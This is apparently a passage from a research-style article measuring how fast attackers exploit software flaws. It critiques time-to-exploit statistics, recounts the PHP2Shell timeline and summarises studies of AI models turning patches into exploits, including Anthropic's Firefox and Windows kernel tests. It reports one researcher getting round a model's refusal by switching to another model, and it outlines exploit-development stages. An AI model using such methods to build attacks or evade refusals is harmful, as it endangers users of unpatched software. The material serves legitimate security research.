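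The site fills gaps before 2022 with dates from VulnCheck's collection of public exploit code, which make up 19% of all the site's dates. The interval for those flaws ends when exploit code became public, while the interval for later flaws ends at a sign of exploitation. The older and newer medians therefore measure partly different things.

#### Criticism and changes to the site

In *Zero Day Clock*, a post on the blog *Rants of a deranged squirrel*, Jericho argues that the chart reflects skewed data more than faster attackers. Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial database that competes with the free catalogues, and likes the idea of the project. One complaint is that the site defined time-to-exploit in two ways. Its main page measured from "CVE disclosure" to confirmed exploitation, while another page measured from public disclosure to the availability of an exploit.

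Jericho also objects to using CVE dates as disclosure dates, because a CVE record can appear long after a flaw becomes public. If a researcher publishes a flaw on 1 May, attackers use it on 8 May and the CVE record appears on 10 May, the site records an attack two days before disclosure. Errors like this inflate the number of apparent zero-days. Jericho quotes the site's zero-day count for 2024 as 320, compared with 89 in VulnDB. Some of that gap comes from the site's definition of a zero-day, which includes any flaw with evidence of exploitation on the day of publication, even if a patch was already out.

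The criticism of the early years is that hardly anyone kept such catalogues in 2018. Jericho adds that intrusion-detection systems had long since moved from signatures for individual CVE identifiers to more general ones. They recorded attacks without saying which flaw the attacker used, and someone would have had to match them up years later. (Jericho dates the start of CISA's catalogue to October 2022, almost a year too late, but the argument holds with the correct date.)

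Zero Day Clock has changed its definition of the interval more than once. An early version ended the interval at the first working exploit and counted the creation of proof-of-concept repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. Under the current FAQ, in Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, the interval ends at the first confirmed sign of exploitation in the wild, and those repositories no longer count. This resolves the complaint about conflicting definitions. The FAQ also lists as a limitation that right-censoring biases recent values downward. But the site still starts the interval at the NVD date, and its thesis is still that the window for defenders is approaching zero.

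Other writers have repeated the figures without these cautions. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) uses them to argue that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act relies on outdated assumptions, and describes the window as "now measured collapsing toward zero". The paper notes that an exponential curve closely fits the yearly medians (R² = 0.98). The close fit shows that the medians fall smoothly, but they would also fall smoothly if each newer group of flaws had simply been public for less time.

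### The same 90 days for every year

Lbath and colleagues avoided right-censoring by giving every flaw the same amount of time to be listed. They counted only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record. They excluded records that had been public for less than 104 days when their data ended on 31 October 2026, so the last usable records are from mid-July. Starting in 2022 also keeps CISA's opening batch out of the comparison.

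The median time from record to listing was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA listed 24–30% of each year's entries on or before the day of the record. Neither measure has a trend, although Mandiant's average fell steeply over the same years.

Rapid7's 5.0 days for 2025 fits this range, but its 8.5 days for 2024 does not, most likely because of late listings. The mean for 2024 was 61 days, so that group must include some waits of many months, which a 90-day limit excludes. If Rapid7 counted both years up to the same date, late listings for the 2024 flaws also had an extra year to turn up. Rapid7 reports that the number of exploited new flaws with severity scores of 7 to 10 rose from 71 to 146, which means more attacks to deal with but doesn't show that each one came sooner.

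A fixed window can make a real speed-up look like a slowdown. If attackers used to exploit a certain flaw after 200 days and now exploit a similar one after 60, the new case enters the 90-day window as a slow one and raises the median. Such a change would also put more flaws in the window, so counts can help reveal it. VulnCheck's counts of flaws exploited within 31 days have barely changed since 2024, so there is little sign of attacks moving into the first month.

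CISA's rules also limit how small a change the data can reveal. *ThreatLens* explains that CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. A zero-day that attackers have used for a month may not be listed until there is a patch or workaround, in which case its interval will be about the same as that of a zero-day they began using the day before the fix. If attackers cut their time from two days to two hours but CISA still needed three days to gather evidence, the median would not change. The flat median is therefore good evidence against a change of weeks, but weak evidence about changes of hours.

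Lbath and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Defenders may have handled more findings, and more severe ones, at the same pace as before. Alternatively, attackers may not yet use AI systems at scale, or may use them in ways that aren't recorded in the catalogues. The records aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### What an exploitation date records

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found exploitation dates for 3,756 of their 3,758 identifiers. They traced each date to the record that supplied it, and few of the dates came from anyone observing an attack.

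| Origin of the exploitation date | Identifiers |
|---|---|
| Day a catalogue listed the flaw | 2,401 |
| Copy of a catalogue listing | 87 |
| First-hand detection | 875 |
| Telegram post classified by a language model | 343 |
| Other sightings | 50 |

About two-thirds of the dates record when a flaw was listed in a catalogue. All but two of the 875 first-hand detections come from honeypots (decoy machines that record attempts to attack them) run by the security organisation Shadowserver. Even these detections can be late, because a honeypot records only attacks on itself, and only once it is set up to detect the particular flaw.

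Many listings also come in batches. On 14 October 2023, an import of Shadowserver's history added 324 flaws in a single day. On 19 June 2026, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's own database took in 2,523 entries from a catalogue called Previdian. Of the 3,756 exploitation dates, 1,041 fall on days with batch imports like these, but the attacks began earlier, often by years.

The security company runZero found a similar delay in CISA's catalogue. Ready-made exploit tools often came out days, weeks or even years before CISA listed the vulnerability. The release of a tool doesn't prove that anyone was using it, but it makes it even less likely that attacks began on the listing date.

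Some errors make exploitation look early instead. In Previdian, 375 of the 3,302 entries had a listing time that matched the CVE record's publication time to the second, apparently because the catalogue had used that time to fill a blank field. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy first treated these times as real, which raised the number of flaws that seemed to be attacked before disclosure from 69 to 157. Most of the extra cases were early by a fraction of a second. The Zero Day Clock does not use Previdian, but any catalogue that filled blank fields this way would make the time from disclosure to exploitation falsely appear to be zero.

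Only 590 of the identifiers also have a patch date. Among the pairs of dates with a clear order and no batch listing, the recorded patch came before the recorded exploitation in 307 cases, by a median of 188 days. In 59 cases it came afterwards, by a median of 7.6 days. For 50 of those 59, the exploitation date was only the date of a catalogue listing, and 42 of the patch dates came from the Linux distributor Red Hat, which may publish its fix well after the original developers do. A late listing makes the period without a patch look too short and a late patch date makes it look too long, so the error could go in either direction.

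### Two decades of public exploit code

Publication of exploit code (X − D) is easier to date than an attack because posted code usually carries a date, and the records go back further. The antivirus company Symantec found that the average time from disclosure to exploit code dropped from 6.4 days to 6.0 in the first half of 2005, which ASIS International's *Zero-Day Approaches* (2005) called frightening. Symantec's *Internet Security Threat Report* (2006) put the average for the next half-year at 6.8 days. Patches took 49 days on average, so even two decades before AI became part of the discussion, exploit code was usually public well before the fix.

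*Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) covered 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and found public exploit code for 3,164. The median time from disclosure to public exploit code was 2 days, but a small number of exploits that appeared much later raised the mean to 91 days.

Symantec reported every six months, so its average of 6 days probably left out exploits that took years to appear. Householder and colleagues had six years of data, so their higher mean of 91 days doesn't show that exploit writers had slowed down. A median is less sensitive to those late cases, and it has hardly changed. Lbath and colleagues searched Exploit-DB, GitHub and Metasploit, a widely used collection of attack tools, and found a median of 1 to 2 days from CVE record to public exploit code in each year from 2020 to 2025, followed by 5 days in 2026.

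Public exploit code therefore took slightly longer to appear in the year when AI systems became good at writing it. This might be because of the surge in new CVE records in 2026, or because researchers became more cautious about publishing. The delay provides little evidence about code that attackers write for themselves, which never reaches these archives.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report a median of 610 days for what appears to be the same interval. They looked only at flaws with evidence of exploitation, many of them old, and dated exploit code using Exploit-DB and channel posts. Their data would not include earlier exploits published elsewhere.

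### How much of the fall remains

Late record-keeping would produce most of the Zero Day Clock's fall from 771 days to 68, and right-censoring could account for the last step to zero. But the two groups of flaws published just after CISA and VulnCheck began their work are better evidence of a real change. The number exploited by the day of publication rose from about 153 in 2022 to about 298 in 2024. Right-censoring can't explain this rise, because exploitation after the day of publication doesn't affect the count, though evidence of earlier exploitation may still surface.

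Wider coverage might explain the increase. Garrity links the growth in exploited flaws from 2024 to WordPress security firms, which had begun issuing large numbers of CVE records for plugin flaws. In CISA's catalogue, which covers a narrower range of software, Lbath and colleagues found no rise in the share of flaws listed by the day of their CVE record. Some of the increase in the wider catalogue may still be real, especially for website software, but that would mean attackers exploited more flaws immediately, not that they took less time over each one.

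The comparable figures have hardly changed since 2024, the period in which AI systems improved most. VulnCheck counted 196, 194 and about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days, and the median time to CISA listing varied by only a few days. VulnCheck's other figure did drop from 120 to 80 days, but probably because of a few dozen flaws that attackers began exploiting after the first month. VulnCheck's data end in June and those of Lbath and colleagues end in mid-July, so neither covers flaws disclosed in the autumn of 2026.

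## Attacks that begin before a patch exists

An attack that begins before the patch is not necessarily fast, because the attacker may have found the flaw years earlier and used it quietly until somebody noticed. Attackers get ahead of the vendor by finding the flaw themselves, buying it from someone who has found it, or picking up a leak or a hint while the vendor is working on the fix. Only attackers who rely on a leak or a hint are racing the vendor, but every zero-day lowers an average time-to-exploit such as Mandiant's.

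### How many zero-days, and who uses them

Google publishes a yearly count of zero-days exploited in the wild. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 for 2025. The count was between about 60 and 100 in every year from 2021 to 2025, higher than in the years before.

| Zero-days exploited in the wild | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 78 | 90 |
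| In enterprise products | – | 36 | 43 |
| In mobile operating systems | 17 | 9 | 15 |
| Attributed to Chinese state espionage | 12 | 5 | at least 10 |
| Attributed to criminals seeking money | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Enterprise products, the equipment and software that organisations run, accounted for 43 of the 2025 zero-days, or 48%. About half of those 43 flaws were in security and networking products such as firewalls. Most devices at the edge of a network lack the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers, so an intruder there can go unnoticed for a long time.

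The yearly count of zero-days was 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so it fluctuated without growing overall. These counts are about what a steady rate would produce. If zero-days came to light independently at the three-year average of 89 a year, chance alone would typically move the yearly count by nine or ten in either direction.

The count can also rise because defences have improved. Phone makers have made single flaws less useful, so attackers sometimes combine three or more in one attack, and Google counts each flaw separately. Charrier and colleagues think these chains explain part of the rise in mobile zero-days from 9 to 15. Researchers also recovered more full chains in 2025, whereas in earlier years they had often found only one part.

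Google's average of 11 zero-days a month for January to August 2026 looks more like growth. The total of 88 is almost as many as in all of 2025. But August was unusually busy, and without it the year would have been on course for about 113, not far above the record.

Investigators have linked fewer than half of the 2025 zero-days to an attacker, according to SecurityWeek. Among the cases that Google could attribute, commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware, accounted for more zero-days than state espionage groups for the first time. Their customers can attack before a patch exists without needing the skill or time to find a flaw themselves.

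AI may not make zero-day exploits much cheaper to buy simply by saving labour. According to RAND's press release *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), an exploit's price depends mostly on its value and on how few are for sale, rather than on the work of making it. But prices would fall if AI greatly increased the supply.

Attackers sometimes steal material to help them find new flaws. Charrier and colleagues link China to a 2025 campaign in which intruders stole intellectual property, possibly including source code, from technology companies. The intruders could search any stolen code for new flaws in products that the companies' customers use.

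Criminals were using a zero-day in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a set of programs for running a company, by 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch existed. Even a company that installed every patch on the day it came out could have been a victim. Google found suspicious activity going back to 10 July. In late September, it began tracking emails to executives in which the attackers said they had stolen data from the executives' organisations.

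### How long a flaw can stay secret

In their 2012 study *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras measured how long zero-day attacks went on before anyone disclosed the flaw. Earlier researchers had estimated this from the dates of public proof-of-concept code. According to eWeek, Bilge and Dumitras instead used records of real attacks, which Symantec had collected from 11 million computers belonging to customers who agreed to share the data.

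*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) describes a method for finding past zero-day attacks. The researchers identified malicious files that antivirus software had eventually linked to known flaws, then searched older records to see when those files had first appeared on anyone's computer. If a file appeared before the flaw became public, they had found a zero-day attack that might have escaped notice at the time.

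The 2012 paper "Before We Knew It" identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 not previously known to have been used as zero-days. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, and 312 days on average. If Google's researchers missed zero-days at the same rate today, the real number would be more than twice their count. Detection has probably improved since 2012, but measuring by how much would require a similar search of old records.

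The 312-day average probably leaves out the longest cases, because the researchers could not include flaws that were still secret when the study ended. They would also have missed attacks that put no file on a monitored computer, such as a break-in through a firewall.

Threatpost's *Zero-Day Attacks Thrive for Months Before Disclosure* reports that the volume of attacks grew up to 100,000-fold after disclosure. Before then, a few attackers were using each flaw on a few chosen targets. For most organisations the danger came after disclosure, even though a statistic based on the first attack would record these flaws as exploited hundreds of days earlier.

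Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* presents RAND's analysis of 207 exploits that a private group of exploit developers held between 2002 and 2016, and of the flaws those exploits used. RAND calls the group BUSBY and treats it as a stand-in for a nation-state. The group had bought only 4% of the flaws from outsiders.

Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so a simple average of the completed lifetimes would have been too short. RAND used Kaplan–Meier analysis, a method from medical research that accounts for patients who are still alive at the end of a trial. It estimated that flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

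The lifetimes are much longer than the 312 days in the Symantec data, partly because RAND counted from when the group found the flaw, while Bilge and Dumitras counted from the first attack they could see. Owners who seldom use an exploit also give defenders fewer chances to notice it.

The group built an exploit in 31 days or less in more than 70% of cases. If AI cut a month's work to two days, a zero-day that stays secret for 6.9 years would be useful for about 29 more days, an increase of about 1%. The same saving should help attackers far more with n-days, flaws that already have a patch, because each day gives defenders more time to install the fix.

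### Why low rediscovery justified secrecy

The yearly rediscovery rate of about 5.7%, on which the 90-day disclosure custom relied, comes from the same RAND data. RAND took the flaws the group held at the start of each year, calculated the share that other people had found and published by the end of that year, and took the median across years. The rate was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years.

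The risk for a newly found flaw was probably higher than these medians suggest. If a quarter of flaws become public within 1.51 years, about 17% of those still secret become public each year, or nearly 5% every 90 days. A median also doesn't show the occasional year in which many flaws become public at once. RAND could compare the group's flaws only with public knowledge. Rival spies or criminals may have known some of them too, and that overlap matters most to a potential victim.

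Even at 5%, keeping a flaw secret until it was fixed was the safer choice. If a vendor needs 90 days to fix a flaw, a researcher who tells only the vendor takes perhaps a one-in-twenty chance that it will become public before the fix. A researcher who publishes immediately lets every attacker use the flaw for 90 days, and the Symantec data suggest how sharply attacks might increase.

Governments that keep flaws for spying make a similar calculation. Ablon gives two reasons why low rediscovery favours keeping them. Flaws may be so hard to find that rivals are unlikely to have the same one, or so plentiful that fixing one barely protects anybody. But if the government's own citizens use the software, any chance that an adversary has the same flaw may be too risky.

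AI makes a secret flaw easier for others to find, which weakens the case for secrecy. Suppose it made each secret flaw a hundred times as likely to come out on any given day. The chance of a flaw coming out within 90 days would rise from 0.87% to about 58%. With a 30-day deadline, the chance would still be about 25%, so the shorter deadlines that Project Zero and Anthropic have announced would reduce the risk, but not to its earlier level.

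The hundredfold increase is hypothetical, and the actual increase depends on how much different searchers' findings overlap. Rediscovery of any particular flaw will rise more slowly than total discoveries if AI mostly finds flaws that nobody could have found before, but it could rise faster if thousands of people use the same few models to search the same popular programs. Anthropic's report of more frequent rediscovery suggests substantial overlap.

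### A criminal exploit that Google attributes to AI

Criminals can also use AI to search for vulnerabilities. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Several prominent criminal groups were planning to use it in a mass attack on a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. The exploit bypassed the tool's second login check, but an attacker still needed a valid username and password.

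Google is highly confident that an AI model helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit, but does not believe the model was its own Gemini. Much of its evidence is the style of the code. The script was full of explanatory notes like those in a programming tutorial, had a tidy textbook layout, and included a severity score that the model had apparently made up.

The style is good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the script. Google relies more on the type of mistake as evidence that a model found the flaw. The tool's developer had written an exception that contradicted the login rule. Traditional scanners tend to miss such errors because the tool still runs normally, whereas language models can compare what the code does with what the developer seems to have intended.

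Google told the tool's developers about the flaw and believes it may have prevented the exploit's use in the planned attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably hindered the attack, and that a patch is now available. If nobody used the exploit on a real target, the flaw does not meet Google's definition of a zero-day exploited in the wild. It would then be left out of the yearly count and any average time-to-exploit, even though criminals had a working exploit before the patch.

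### When a hint is enough

Open-source developers often discuss a fix in public before they release it. Willison (2026) relates in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that these discussions usually take a few days and that a release within a week or two is reasonable. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported that his website began receiving probes within about ten minutes of the start of one such discussion. He took this as a sign that automated programs were watching public code.

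The ten-minute interval suggests a connection, but automated scanners constantly test websites for common flaws. Coincidence is hard to rule out without knowing how many similar probes the site received on an ordinary day. A probe is also only evidence of an attempted attack, not a successful one.

Madhavapeddy's own experiment is stronger evidence. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying that his AI agents could find the exploit from only a rough idea of what it was about, well before the public patch. When one model, Claude Fable, refused the task, he switched to another, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and an attacker could do the same.

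Like Madhavapeddy, an attacker who hears a rumour knows that there is a flaw to find. Knowing that a flaw exists and roughly where it lies removes most of the search. In the past, the attacker might still have needed days of expert reading, so many rumours would not have been worth the effort. If an agent can do the reading cheaply, people can follow up every rumour.

According to Willison, Madhavapeddy also points out that this speed seems incompatible with how open-source projects handle embargoes, the agreed periods of secrecy before a fix. Willison adds that, if so, those projects need new processes. An embargo usually involves several groups, such as the original developers and the companies that distribute their software. Each additional person can accidentally reveal something, and even a vague remark may now be enough for an attacker to find the flaw.

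The number of reports also strains maintainers. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said on the forum Hacker News that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the latest month, roughly 240 times the old monthly rate. About three-quarters of the reports contained something worth examining. GitHub used to assign CVE identifiers to the project's flaws in two or three days but was now taking three to four weeks. Craig-Wood therefore released fixes before the identifiers were ready, which widens the gap between disclosure and CVE record that Jericho criticised.

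### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites, according to a passage quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). In October 2026 PHP's developers fixed two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run programs on a web server without logging in. Some websites went offline while their owners installed the update.

The following dates come from Amazon, from GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), and from the security company Wiz and the PHP Foundation, both as quoted by Willison. GreyNoise is a company that watches for attacks using sensors across the internet.

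| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August | Wiz finds the first flaw with the help of AI models |
| 24 August | Wiz reports its findings to PHP's security team |
| 21 September | PHP acknowledges the reports and starts on a coordinated fix |
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy machine records an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell |
| 20 October | The flaws' CVE identifiers leak; a video shows an exploit working |
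| 21 October | GreyNoise sees its first related activity at 08:36 UTC; patches come out at 14:00 |
| 26 October | CISA adds both flaws to its catalogue |
| 28 October | GreyNoise sees the first successful attack on one of its sensors |

Two days after discovering the flaw, Wiz confirmed that it worked against WordPress, the website software. Another 61 days passed before users had a patch, including four weeks between Wiz's report and PHP's acknowledgement. AI had shortened the research, but the flaw still had to stay secret while people arranged the fix.

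Moses, writing for Amazon's security blog, reports that the attempt on 17 October, four days before disclosure, came through a commercial service that hides its users' addresses. It is unclear how the sender knew about the flaw. The leak on 20 October came too late to explain the attempt. The remaining explanations are an earlier leak, an independent discovery, or a test by someone who had been told about the flaw in confidence.

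Independent discovery is plausible, because both Wiz and Calif, whose researchers also look for flaws with AI, reported the PHP problems. If both companies found the same flaw, at least one rediscovery took place within about two months.

On 20 October, the two CVE identifiers alone were enough to end the embargo. They began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC, without technical details, and PHP responded by announcing the update early and moving its release forward by a day. At around 20:00, Calif published a video of its exploit by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies spread, and the PHP Foundation believes they helped other people write their own proofs of concept sooner. GreyNoise recorded its first related activity about twelve and a half hours after the video, more than five hours before the patch was released.

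*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. By 28 October, GreyNoise had counted 209,276 exploitation attempts. Amazon had reported one attempt from before disclosure. The two companies use different sensors, so their counts are not directly comparable, but the pattern resembles the surge that Bilge and Dumitras found.

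Few of those attempts are known to have succeeded. GreyNoise had confirmed two successes, both from the same address, although only its vulnerable sensors could record a success. This gap between attempts and confirmed successes may explain why press accounts differ. Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, described large-scale exploitation, while SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported the opposite. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that hackers linked to China aimed at targets in four countries, and that 24 firewalls and a network with ties to the US government were compromised.

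Depending on the evidence, the first attack on PHP2Shell came four days before the patch (Amazon's decoy), about five hours before it (GreyNoise's first activity), five days after it (CISA's listing) or nearly seven days after it (GreyNoise's first confirmed success). A study that relies on CISA's dates will record that attackers took five days to exploit this pair of flaws.

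## Turning a published fix into a working exploit

Attackers who get no leak or hint can wait for the patch. A patch removes a flaw by changing the program, so anyone with both the old and new versions can compare them and see what changed. This comparison, called patch diffing, is easiest with open-source software, where the change is public text. It also works on products such as Windows, whose customers receive only compiled code, the machine instructions a computer runs.

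### What a patch gives away

Many flaws exist because a program accepts input it should refuse, and the usual fix is to add a check. The check shows where the flaw is and which inputs trigger it. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with a short invented program. The program reads a number, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and sets aside that much memory. It can only hold numbers up to 2³² − 1, and larger results wrap round, counting up again from zero. An input at the top of the range therefore gets a tiny block of memory, and the program may later write past the end of it.

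The patch adds one comparison, which stops the program if the sum is not larger than the input. Only three of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs fail it: 2³² − 3, 2³² − 2 and 2³² − 1. Random guessing would almost never find one, but someone who has read the check can work out all three with simple arithmetic.

Brumley and colleagues state the general problem in the same terms. Let P be the old program, P′ the patched one, and φ a rule that classes each run as safe or unsafe. The attacker needs an input x for which φ(P(x)) is unsafe and φ(P′(x)) is safe. Researchers who test AI systems today use much the same criterion. They usually count an input as a success only if it crashes the old version but not the new one.

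Some patches make the flaw harder to find. A programmer may fix an overflow by enlarging the buffer instead of adding a check that would point to the flaw. A security fix may also arrive among many unrelated changes. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) pairs old and new versions of real programs in a benchmark of 100 flaws. The median pair differed by 1,003 lines of source code in about 30 files.

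### From the changed code to control

After locating the change, the attacker has to work out what the old code did wrong and under what conditions. The next step is to build a proof of concept, which is a file, web page or network message that triggers the flaw. Because the faulty code may lie deep inside the program, this input must pass through all the earlier processing and arrive in the right form.

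Turning a crash into control takes several more steps. A memory error may at first let the attacker corrupt only a few bytes. The attacker tries to turn that into a reliable way to read and write memory, uses it to find the program's code and data, and then redirects the program to other instructions. Modern systems have a defence against most of these steps. They load code and data at random addresses, place marker values in memory that reveal an overwrite, and confine risky code to a sandbox, a closed-off area with little access to the rest of the machine. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides this process into 16 separately testable capabilities, from running the faulty line to running the attacker's own code.

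Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) describes how long the stages of turning a patch into an exploit took human experts. The company, which reverse-engineered patches a couple of times a month, found that the hardest part was building an input that reached the changed function. Standard methods of gaining control worked about half the time, and otherwise this step could take several days. The exploit then needed adjusting for each version of the target.

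Software makers have added many defences since 2008, so gaining control is probably now the longest stage for well-protected software such as browsers and operating systems. Many web flaws, such as the 1996 flaw in phf, don't involve this stage.

### Automatic exploits in 2008

Concern about how quickly a patch can be turned into an exploit predates language models. In *The Patch Window is Gone*, Bambenek (2008) recalled a presentation from a few years earlier that showed the time from patch to exploit falling to a few days. Work by Brumley and colleagues, who had automated part of the process without machine learning, prompted the article.

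Their system compared the two compiled versions and listed the checks that the patch had added. For each check, it built a formula describing the inputs that would reach the check and fail it. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, then looked for such an input, and the researchers tested the result on the old version. The method worked on all five Microsoft programs they tried. Including the comparison, each exploit took between 28 seconds and a little over six minutes to produce. For three of the flaws, the researchers knew of no public exploit.

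Errata Security objected that the five inputs Brumley and colleagues called exploits were not working exploits. Brumley and colleagues used "exploit" for any input that makes the unpatched program do something unsafe. One of the five froze the computer, one let an outsider read protected files, and three crashed a program. Errata Security said they had automated only the quickest step, which seldom took an expert more than a couple of minutes. The objection is mostly fair, although Brumley and colleagues did gain control in the three crash cases by repeating each attack until the memory happened to be laid out as they needed.

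They were most concerned that some people receive patches before others. At the time, it took about a day for 80% of the machines using Windows Update to contact it, so someone who got the patch early could attack those still waiting. One proposed remedy was to send everyone an encrypted patch, then release the short key to everyone at once. Another was to hide the important change among meaningless ones, but Errata Security replied that this would make patches buggier and that attackers would soon write tools to defeat it.

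### What models could do with public descriptions

The 2008 method needed a newly added check and a formula that a solver could handle. A language model can also work from an ordinary written description. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the CVE descriptions of 15 known flaws, along with a web browser, a command line and web search. The code connecting the model to these tools was only 91 lines long.

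Given descriptions of the 15 flaws, GPT-4 exploited 13 (87%) within five tries. A single try succeeded 40% of the time and cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per success. Nine other models exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in a third of cases but exploited only one of the 15.

Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, rejected the conclusion. The sample was small and consisted mostly of common types of web flaw, some in obscure software. Rohlf also pointed out that thousands of vulnerabilities become public every year, and that Fang and colleagues had kept only open-source ones they could reproduce. The trade publication The Stack quotes Rohlf's complaint that they did not release their prompts, although Fang and colleagues offered theirs on request. The web search is a further problem. GPT-4 could not have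 memorised the eleven flaws that became public after its training data ended, but it could have looked for an exploit that someone had already published.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported much lower figures from a larger test in *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*. They picked web flaws at random from five common types, keeping those they could reproduce, until they had 100. They then gave two models progressively more information.

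| Information given | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Public description | 8% | 8% |
| Description and patch | 13% | 20% |
| Description, patch and affected files | 21% | 34% |
| Further relevant code added | 38% | 54% |
| Worked examples and feedback added | 68% | 72% |

Given only a description, these models succeeded on 8% of flaws, compared with 87% for the older GPT-4 in the earlier study. GPT-4 could explore the running website and had five tries, whereas Zhao and colleagues at first only asked the models to write an answer. The choice of flaws probably also explains some of the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added feedback from failed attempts, success rose to around 70%, so the models' main limitation had been a lack of information about the target.

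### Anthropic's study of patched flaws

*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) gives the most detailed measurement of the step from patch to exploit. It comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and covers tests on one product with public source code and one without.

#### Firefox

The first set consisted of 18 security patches that Mozilla shipped in February and March 2026 for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Each model worked on an isolated computer with a command line, a text editor and no internet access. The model received the source-code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. Xiao and colleagues removed Mozilla's test for the flaw and withheld the security advisory and the original bug report.

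Six models each had three trials per patch. A trial ended when the model signaled that it was finished or had used three million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). A trial succeeded if the model's input crashed the unpatched engine but not the patched one.

Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, triggered 14 of the 18 flaws. The first took about 12 minutes, and 13 of them took less than 40 minutes each. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and the older Opus 4.5 only two. In 50 further trials on each flaw, Mythos Preview triggered seven flaws every time, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

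In the second round, the models started from a working proof of concept and had another three trials of three million tokens each. An exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript should never be able to reach, and it had to fail against the patched engine. Mythos Preview built eight exploits, Opus 4.8 built two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. The other two models built none.

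Mythos Preview took just under an hour to produce its first exploit and about 12 hours to produce all eight. Mozilla had published the fix behind the first exploit in its source code 18 days before it released the corrected browser. An attacker with the same model could therefore have had a working exploit for the engine before ordinary users could install a fixed version.

The one-hour figure is the sum of the fastest of three attempts to trigger the flaw and the fastest of three attempts to exploit it, so a single attempt would often take longer or fail. It also excludes the time needed to find the right patch. Xiao and colleagues knew that every change in their set was a security fix, and they gave the model Mozilla's severity rating for each. Someone watching Mozilla's code 18 days before the release would first have to pick out the security fix from the ordinary changes.

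#### Windows

The second set contained 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, from January and February 2026. They were too recent to appear in any of the models' training data. The models received the old and new compiled files, Microsoft's public list of function names, an automatic reconstruction of the old code, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's short advisory, but no source code. They could test their programs on a Windows machine running the vulnerable version.

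Each model again had three trials per flaw. Xiao and colleagues rebuilt every submitted program and ran it on a fresh machine from an account with few privileges. They counted a program as a trigger if Windows crashed, and as a full exploit if the account ended up with SYSTEM privileges, which give control of the whole machine. A language model then reran the exploits and checked for cheating.

| Model | Windows flaws triggered (of 21) | Full exploits |
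|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 13 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |

Mythos Preview triggered its first flaw in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, for about $2,200. The eight full exploits cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each. In several trials, Opus 4.8 managed to read and write kernel memory but could not combine these abilities into a full exploit.

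Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and fully exploited at least one that Microsoft put in the lowest category. Administrators who use these ratings to decide which patches can wait may need to reconsider, because the ratings reflect what human researchers would find practical.

#### How far the results reach

Neither set of exploits would be enough to take over a stranger's computer. Xiao and colleagues tested the JavaScript engine on its own, but an attacker using a malicious web page would also have to escape the browser's sandbox. All 21 Windows flaws let someone who can already run programs on a machine gain more control over it, so an attacker would first need another way to run programs there. An attacker could combine the two kinds of exploit, but Xiao and colleagues did not try to. They also left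 out finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, which they acknowledge take time and resources.

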